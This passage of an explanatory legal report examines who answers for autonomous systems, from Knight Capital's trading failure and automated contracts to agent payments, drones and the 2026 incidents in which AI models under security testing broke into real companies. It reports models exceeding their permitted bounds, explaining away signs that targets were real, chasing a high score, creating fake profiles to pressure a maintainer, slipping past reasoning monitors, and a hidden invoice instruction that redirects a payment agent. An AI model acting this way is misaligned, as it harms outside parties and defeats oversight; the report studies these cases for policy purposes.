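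| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server started running Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled each order |
| The next 45 minutes | Engineers looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way |

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

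One of the accounts that accumulated positions that morning had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen that did not show the limits. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not tell where they came from. Like the remote supervisor of 40 taxis, they could see the problem but had little chance of stopping it in time. Knight also lacked the written guidance they most needed, on when to disconnect a faulty system.

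Knight agreed to pay a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order was against the company alone, not the technician or the chief executive. The chief executive's annual certificate had been defective because it said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

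Knight broke the rule by not having adequate controls, so the regulator did not have to attribute an intention to the software or find an employee who foresaw the disaster. An offence of running a driverless taxi fleet without reasonable precautions would work the same way.

Knight's case is easier than many involving AI agents, though. Its program did one job in a closely regulated market, and Knight bore most of the loss itself, so it had a strong reason to be careful even without a regulator. A company whose agent mainly harms other people has less reason to be careful, and a penalty of this size would do little to change that.

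### Britain's named managers

Britain also makes individuals answer for what happens in their part of a firm. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to penalise bank executives because so many decisions belonged to committees. Under the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, the regulator must approve each senior manager, and each must have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

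Regulators have already used the regime to fine a manager in charge of technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the bank's supplier was ready.

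This approach helps when several employees each know part of a problem and nobody knows all of it, because the regulator asks whose job it was to manage the risk rather than who knew about it. The closest equivalent in road law is the person a British self-driving company may have to nominate to answer for its safety information. But that person has to prove that they took precautions, whereas under the senior managers regime the regulator has to prove the manager's failure. Germany's technical supervisor is less similar, because a senior manager does not have to approve individual trades.

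A firm could still appoint a manager who has the title but not the budget or authority to change anything. The reasonable steps test gives that person some protection, since a regulator should consider what they could have done.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, applied this thinking to AI agents in November 2026. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm builds or buys an AI system. Firms have to show that they understand how autonomous the system is and how to control it in real time.

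### Whose act a machine-made contract is

Knight also had to honour most of its accidental trades. No human at Knight had agreed to them, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Lawyers usually describe a contract as an agreement between two parties, so a contract made by software raises the question of who agreed to it, much like the question of who counts as the driver when no human is driving.

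The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person's review, can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

Section 14 works much like Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention. It removes the objection that no human was involved, but does not designate anyone to take the human's place. Other provisions of the same statute attribute an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments explain that this includes what a person does through an electronic agent. The law therefore treats an electronic agent as a tool, despite its name. A company cannot get out of a contract by saying that its software exceeded its authority, as it sometimes could with an employee.

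The act gives some protection to a human who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. If she types 100 instead of 10 and the program gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel the contract, as long as she acts promptly and returns anything she received. The rule does not help a person whose own program makes the mistake.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. The parties may agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not, the law attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This default rule resembles Georgia's definition of a vehicle operator as someone who causes the vehicle to move, and it has the same drawback, because the user may have little influence over what the system does.

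The model law softens this with a provision on unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose a dentist's purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs for the waiting room instead of 10. The supplier could hardly claim it thought she wanted that many. But if the agent ordered 14, the dentist would probably have to pay.

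### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

Courts have had to decide what a party to a contract knew when its software made the contract without human involvement. In April 2017, a fault cut off a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine from outside price data. The exchange's software wrongly classified some customers as unable to cover their loans and bought ether for them to repay what they had borrowed. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, sold the ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Its programmer had set that price as a fallback for times when the exchange had almost no other orders.

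Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A contract might not bind someone who made a serious mistake about its terms if the other side knew of the mistake, so Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew up to the time of the trades. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input, so the relevant thinking had taken place when he wrote the code. He had not expected that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the price, and he had not set out to exploit such a mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

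Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a serious error.

Both approaches have parallels in automated driving. The majority traced the program's conduct back to a person who had made choices earlier, much as Bryant Walker Smith argues that the developer drives an automated vehicle. Lord Mance imagined a human in the program's place, and a British official will have to do the same when a driverless taxi runs a red light.

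Lord Mance's approach seems better suited to AI agents. Nobody writes down the price at which a trained model should sell ether, and its developers may never have thought about ether. If a court looked only at the developers' knowledge, it would rarely find that they knew of a mistake, and a company could keep the profits from mistakes that any human trader would have noticed. The trial judge in *Quoine* limited his reasoning to deterministic programs and left more advanced AI for later cases.

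### The chatbot that gave the wrong answer

Air Canada tried to shift responsibility for wrong advice to its website chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, and it refused to pay.

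In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

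The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But if Air Canada's argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had a claim only against the chatbot. Laws that name only the software as the operator could leave claimants in the same position.

### Whether an unseen purchase was authorised

Suppose a woman gives her AI agent her card details and tells it to buy walking boots for no more than $150. While she is asleep, it buys a pair for $400 from a shop that does not accept returns. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that the agent cannot be held legally responsible under existing American law. The loss could instead fall on her, the bank, the shop or the company that made the agent.

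If an AI agent pays with a consumer's debit card, the American rules are in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E. A payment is unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Software is not a person under this definition, and if the agent is merely her tool, she made the payment herself.

She might argue that the AI company started the payment, but this would probably not help her. The regulation excludes payments by anyone she gave her card or login to, until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Its official commentary makes her liable even when that person exceeds the authority she gave. That is reasonable if she lends her card to a brother who overspends, because she chose him and can ask him for the money back, but it is harsher when she has relied on a company's software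 to keep to a limit.

A credit card gives her more ways to dispute the bill. She can refuse to pay for boots that never arrive or that are not what the shop agreed to supply. But if the shop sent what the agent ordered, the problem is the agent's choice, and these rights may not cover it.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the British regulations based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, which she may do in advance. Her bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. To prove that she consented, the bank must show more than that somebody used her card.

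For most online payments, European rules require the customer to prove her identity in two ways, and they tie her approval to a specific amount and payee. She could not have approved the $400 boots this way while asleep. A shop can instead charge her under a permission she gave earlier. If that permission did not specify the exact amount, and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks. Legislators wrote this rule for cases such as hotel bills and direct debits, but it also fits the boots purchase fairly well. Its weakness is that a shop that did nothing wrong may have to bear the cost.

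### When a fraudster fools the agent

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a harder case. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there without the owner ever seeing the invoice.

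Britain has two ways to get money back, and neither clearly applies when a fraudster deceives only the AI agent and not its owner. Customers can claim a refund for a payment they didn't authorise, but the bank can argue that the owner authorised it by giving the agent permission to pay invoices. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse customers who were tricked into authorising a payment, but those rules cover a fraudster who manages to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer".

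A court could close the gap by treating the agent as the owner's tool throughout. If the agent's payment counts as the owner's, deceiving the agent should count as deceiving the owner. It would be unfair to treat the agent's actions as hers when deciding whether she agreed to the payment, but not when she asks for a refund. A court could instead read her consent narrowly. As RUSI notes, permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details differs from permission to choose whom to pay.

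| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | British bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its spending limit | Probably the customer pays | Probably the customer, unless the goods were missing or not as agreed | Depends on how widely she consented |
| A thief stole the card or login details and used them | The bank, apart from a small sum if she reports it promptly | The card issuer, apart from at most $50 | The bank, unless she was grossly negligent |
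| A fraudster tricked the agent into paying | Unclear | She can dispute the charge if nothing arrives | Unclear |

### Who should pay first

At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). William Widen and Philip Koopman make a similar argument about the manufacturers of automated vehicles. Making the provider bear the loss makes sense for the $400 boots, because only the provider can improve how the agent follows a limit. But a customer might have to spend months proving what she told the agent, over a sum too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

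European payment law already has a better model. It lets licensed companies start payments from a customer's account at a separate bank. If one of these payments is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, and the company must then compensate the bank if the company was at fault. Britain's insurance rules for automated vehicles are similar: the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

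Some providers of AI agents may already need such a licence. Albu reports the FCA's view that whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agents do, not on whether it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA has also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities this might create. It plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Until the framework exists, each bank has to decide for itself whether to accept these payments.

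Some American banks are blocking AI agents. JPMorgan Chase is stopping outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*. Citing an Axios story, 김 (2026), in *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'*, reported that customers had been giving agents their passwords and that banks had found signs that some agents had tried to act independently of their instructions. Banks are also considering read-only access, which would let an agent check a balance but not move money. This would limit the agent much as a permit can keep a taxi off the freeway. Banks have a commercial interest in keeping customers on their own apps, so their safety arguments deserve some scrutiny.

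Card networks want to make agents recognisable. In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa announced schemes that give an agent its own digital payment credential in place of the customer's card number. The customer can set limits on the credential and cancel it without replacing the card. In October 2025 Visa added a way for shops to check that Visa trusts a visiting agent. These credentials are the closest thing yet to number plates for AI agents, although a fraudster's agent can shop without one.

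Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with Mastercard, PayPal and other companies, adds something like a vehicle's data recorder. The customer digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy and under what conditions, and the agent can present this record when it pays. A bank that sees only the $400 charge cannot tell that the limit was $150. With the signed record, it could reject the payment before any money moved, as Knight's controls should have rejected the orders. But the record is only as precise as the instruction, and it would do little to settle a dispute if the customer had signed a request to buy whatever she needed for a walking holiday.

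## AI agents that write code, browse and enter computer systems

The woman whose agent bought the $400 boots had asked it to buy boots, but an agent can also do something unlawful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's computers while working on a different task. AI developers disclosed several such break-ins between July and September 2026. They happened during security tests, in which a developer has a model attack a practice target to measure how well it can hack.

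### The break-ins of 2026

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents involving the company's Claude models. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a piece of secret information to find on a practice machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal in such tests.

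| Model | What happened | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It entered a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and copied user data | It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Its written reasoning explained the signs away, and it continued |
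| An internal research model | It entered an unrelated company's systems | It eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written their reasoning as if the real targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the record, changing the evidence each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which they interpreted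 evidence in ways that justified continuing, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), nobody had told the models to attack the company. They were trying to get a high score and had inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers.

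Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same contractor, the security company Irregular.

### What the companies accepted responsibility for

Anthropic went furthest in accepting responsibility. In its July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it also listed precautions that Irregular could have taken. This statement is a promise about repairs and not an admission of legal liability.

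Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", its contractor, in a statement to CNN that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular replied that it had no open issues left and that the incident was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

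Google said the break-ins caused no damage and that it did not regard them as misalignment, meaning a fault in the model's goals or conduct (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). It also said Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Google informed the three companies but did not think the hacks required public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). Irregular had told four developers about the problem in late July, and Google was the last to make it public, seven weeks later (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

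Irregular and the developers that hired it may not have known which of them was supposed to check the internet connection. According to a source in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), they had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Britain's rules for automated vehicles avoid this kind of dispute by naming the company responsible for a vehicle before it goes on the road. No such rule applied to the tests, so each company decided for itself how much blame to accept and when to tell the public.

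American politicians reacted mainly by asking questions. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta who may approve running a model with reduced safeguards, whether anyone watched the test as it happened, and whether Meta had notified a federal agency. Reuters reported that 29 House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI (*US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General went further and announced a subpoena on 24 August, as part of an investigation rather than a prosecution (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

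Britain's minister for AI told Parliament on 12 October that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies." A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out the details.

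### Why computer-misuse law fits badly

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that if an employee had knowingly broken into Hugging Face by hand, it would have been a crime. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose offences depend on what a person knew or intended (govinfo, the US government's publications site). One covers somebody who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result.

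A prosecutor would struggle to prove that intention in the break-ins. A company's guilt normally depends on its employees' intent, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes, and the employees who started the tests intended to attack only a fictional company. The model's own state of mind is unclear even to its developer. A jury would have less evidence of it than Anthropic, which has the model's complete written reasoning and can examine its internal workings, but still had to withdraw its first account of what Claude believed.

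Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that recklessness offers a way around the problem. They say a company might be reckless if it disables the safeguards on a highly capable model and leaves it connected to outside networks. This fairly describes what some developers did. But in the offence the lawyers cite, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must be intentional, and the developers did not intend their models to enter a stranger's computers.

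The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite also don't involve a program that went somewhere its maker had tried to keep it out of. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him, but he had written it to get into other people's computers. In a 2021 case against Porsche, a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had done unintended damage to a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update to its customers' cars. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder.

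President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. It cannot change what prosecutors must prove, so it does not solve this problem either.

British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person must intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must also know that their act is unauthorised. An engineer who believes that a test is sealed lacks this knowledge. Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can do real harm to computers should be a separate offence.

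Such an offence, like a ban on running a driverless taxi fleet without reasonable precautions, would let a court ask how the company had isolated the test and who had checked the connection. The main objection is that it might discourage security tests, which developers need to learn what a model can do before they release it. Legislators could reduce this risk by punishing poor isolation rather than the test itself. According to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the British government plans to update the Act in its National Security Bill, but the government's briefing notes emphasise helping security professionals do their work.

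Civil claims are easier because a victim suing for negligence does not have to prove intent. California's Assembly Bill 316 would also rule out the defence that the model acted autonomously.

### Whose permission counts: Amazon and Perplexity

The user of an AI shopping agent can log it in to a website, so the agent does not need to guess a password. A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity raised the question of whether the user's permission is enough if the website objects.

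Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon for a customer. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store. Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even when it had the user's.

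The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the statute to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court's view was that the customer accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

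The court relied on how the assistant works. When a customer asks for an item, the assistant sends screenshots from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. The court wrote that the assistant therefore "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). This reasoning helps Perplexity, but it is a little odd, because the assistant's dependence on Perplexity's own servers could also be used to argue that Perplexity was taking part in the access.

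In road-law terms, the court treated the customer as the driver and Perplexity as the maker of her car. This fits a person at her computer who asks for a particular pair of boots, but it fits less well if the agent works overnight and opens pages she has never heard of, because she then has about as much control as a taxi passenger. If courts extended the reasoning to that case, the user might be held responsible for a break-in she knew nothing about.

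The ruling also gives little guidance in cases like Hugging Face's, because a customer can authorize an agent to enter her own Amazon account but not a stranger's system. The judges limited their decision to the facts of the case and left other questions about AI agents open, Retail Insight Network reported. They were reviewing only a temporary order, so they did not finally decide who was right.

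### Who could have prevented a break-in

An agent may involve up to four parties. A developer trains the model, a second company builds an application around it, a business deploys the application, and a user gives it instructions. The Claude tests show that each party controls something different.

| Party | Who it was in the Claude tests | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Trained the model to stop when a target might be real, and run software that blocks dangerous actions |
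| Application builder | Irregular | Closed the internet connection, and chosen a fictional name that no real company used |
| Deploying business | Anthropic | Checked the connection before the tests, and watched them as they ran |
| User | Anthropic, which wrote the instructions | Stated which systems were off limits |

The last of these precautions was probably the easiest. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise. When researchers reran Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 kept going after fairly strong hints, so clear instructions cannot be the only protection.

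Anthropic filled three of the four roles, so it is easier to hold one company responsible than it would be in ordinary business. Suppose an employee of a small accountancy firm asks an agent to find out what a competitor charges. The agent reaches a login page, guesses the password and returns with a confidential price list. The employee did not order this and would hardly have thought to forbid it. Her firm could have limited the agent to a list of websites. The application's builder could have prevented it from logging in with any password the firm had not supplied. The developer could have trained the model to treat a login page as a boundary.

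The developer can make the most difference, because better training would help every business that uses the model. But only the firm knows what this agent is for and which passwords it needs. A fair rule would give duties to both, as Britain does with the authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator. The firm could compensate the competitor first and then recover the money from the builder or developer, as British insurers can after an automated vehicle's crash. The employee should answer only for what she ordered or could plainly see happening.

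Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has addressed this chain more systematically than most governments. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before using it, divide responsibility among developers, suppliers, deployers and users, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who work with it. The framework is voluntary, so a competitor whose prices the agent has taken cannot sue anyone for ignoring it, though it can help the accountancy firm write a better contract with its supplier.

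Limiting access is probably the most useful part of this advice, and it does not depend on the model's judgement. Guidance summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* likewise recommends starting with low-risk tasks, giving an agent only the access it needs and using temporary credentials. Like an operational design domain, these limits work only if somebody enforces them. Anthropic's tests were supposed to exclude the internet, but nobody had checked that they did.

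### Identifiers in place of number plates

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but could not tell whose it was. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models were responsible until they saw the announcement. Two of the companies whose systems Claude had entered noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. An identifier showing which company ran the agent would have shortened the search in all of these cases.

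Perplexity's dispute with Amazon shows why companies might not give their agents identifiers voluntarily. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. A number plate is different because a driver gains nothing by leaving it off and risks a fine. If every website can turn away labelled agents, a company that labels its agent honestly is at a commercial disadvantage. A law requiring identifiers would therefore also have to settle when a website may refuse an agent, which the Ninth Circuit has not decided.

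The agent may also remove the label. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent reportedly created fake online profiles to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who did not approve its code, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. An agent that can pose as several humans can presumably leave out a line of text identifying it as software.

The identifier should therefore be where the agent cannot change it, such as in the network equipment that connects the developer's servers to the internet. Singapore's framework recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to a person or department that answers for it. This works well inside one organisation. To identify a stranger's agent on the internet, somebody would also need to keep a register that a victim like Hugging Face could search, as police can look up a number plate. These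 measures would still miss agents that people run on their own computers.

### Logs in place of data recorders

Anthropic had a complete record of what each model did and wrote, far more than a vehicle's data recorder stores. But nobody had read the logs closely enough to prevent the incidents. The earliest happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

Reading the logs is a large job. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records, using AI to help, and missed one of the incidents. It then widened the search to 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A law that only required companies to keep logs would produce a lot of evidence but do little to improve safety, so the law should also require companies to check the logs, at least for signs that an agent has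 left its permitted area.

The check should focus on the agent's actions. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to classify the environment as simulated. Noam Kolt's warning about trusting an agent's written reasoning therefore also applies to monitoring software. A record of which computers the model contacted would have been harder to dismiss as part of a simulation.

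Victims also need to be able to read their own logs. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Mishcon de Reya points out that the attacking model, unlike the defenders' models, had its refusals switched off.

### A company that answers and a person who can stop the agent

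If a rule had named one responsible company in advance, the break-ins of summer 2026 might still have happened, but Meta could not have answered a regulator by pointing to Irregular, and Google could not have decided for itself that its incidents did not need disclosing. The company that runs a test is the obvious one to name, since it chooses the contractor and decides to switch the safeguards off. British law on automated vehicles offers a useful addition, a criminal offence for hiding what the company knew. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards and who approved it. If a regulator could demand that record, it would work rather like a safety case.

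Somebody must also be able to stop the agent. The Claude test runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which left far more time to intervene than at a red light. A person who checked once an hour could have ended most of them early. Approving every step would have been impractical, though, because OpenAI's models took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, or at least one every ten seconds on average. Software has to monitor the agent constantly and alert a human when something looks wrong. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it developed them after it knew what to look for.

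Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that some members of the House of Lords want the government to have the power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. This power would help if a company refused to act. In the 2026 incidents, the companies were willing to stop their tests but did not know they needed to, so the government would not have used it.

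Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code would require Microsoft's models themselves to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the behavior in the Claude incidents, where the models kept looking for a solution after they could not reach the practice target. The code resembles the proposal in *Law-Following AI*, except that a company writes the rules and can change them.

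The draft has not yet shaped any model, because Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Its rule would also depend on the model recognising that it was about to break a rule. Opus 4.7 would probably have recognised this if someone had told it that the company was off limits. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the harmful software would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not on the real internet.

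## Drones, ships and delivery robots

Drones, cargo ships and delivery robots can also travel with no human on board. As with cars, much of the law on them dates from when someone was always on board or at the controls. But lawmakers have treated them somewhat differently from driverless cars.

### The remote pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has regulated most commercial drones in the United States since 2016 under rules called Part 107. Every flight must have a remote pilot in command, who has passed a test and holds a certificate. She is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. She must check the drone before take-off, be sober, give way to all other aircraft and report serious accidents.

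Part 107 therefore leaves nearly all of a pilot's duties with one person on the ground. The FAA did not need a legal fiction, because that person either flies the drone or can take control of it immediately.

A drone's pilot or a network of observers must keep it in sight throughout the flight unless the FAA grants a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. The pilot also needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. These limits make it fair to hold the pilot responsible, since she can see a power line ahead and has no other drone to watch. But they rule out a large delivery service, because people would have to keep each parcel in sight all the way to the customer's garden.

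### An early treaty answer

Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, bars aircraft from flying without a pilot over a member state's territory unless that state has specially authorised the flight. States must also ensure that these flights are controlled so that they do not endanger civil aircraft.

The Chicago Convention lets each state decide whether aircraft may fly over its territory without a pilot, so nobody has had to argue that software is a pilot. The drawback is that a pilotless aircraft needs permission from each country it flies over. The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, written five years later, instead requires every vehicle to have a driver. In 2022, Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention, which also applies country by country, put driverless cars in much the same position as pilotless aircraft.

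### Part 108 and the operating company

In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposal as a shift away from a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. The rules would cover low-altitude work such as delivering parcels, spraying crops and inspecting infrastructure, but would not allow drones to carry people.

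Part 108 would make the company responsible for its flights and would not require a certified pilot. The company would need a permit or, for larger and riskier operations, a certificate. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 drones in service. It would have to appoint an operations supervisor to oversee the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators to follow flights as they happen and intervene if needed. The FAA expects the drones to fly largely by themselves, so a coordinator might tell one to land but would not steer it.

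Suppose a drone carrying medicine flies into a power line. Under Part 107, investigators would ask what the remote pilot saw and did. Under Part 108, they would mostly ask whether the company had planned the route properly, kept its maps up to date and trained its staff. Those are better questions about a drone that was flying itself, because a coordinator following many drones might not have noticed the danger in time.

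The disadvantage is that a flight coordinator would have less personal reason than a remote pilot to refuse to fly in a high wind. The FAA can take away a remote pilot's certificate, but a coordinator would have no pilot's certificate to lose, and her employer loses money whenever she cancels a delivery. The FAA could still act against the company's permit, but only once it knew about the problem.

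The FAA has not yet issued a final rule. It missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 set by an executive order, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). Congress set a later deadline of 7 December. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House office that reviews regulations still had the rule, which it had received on 10 July.

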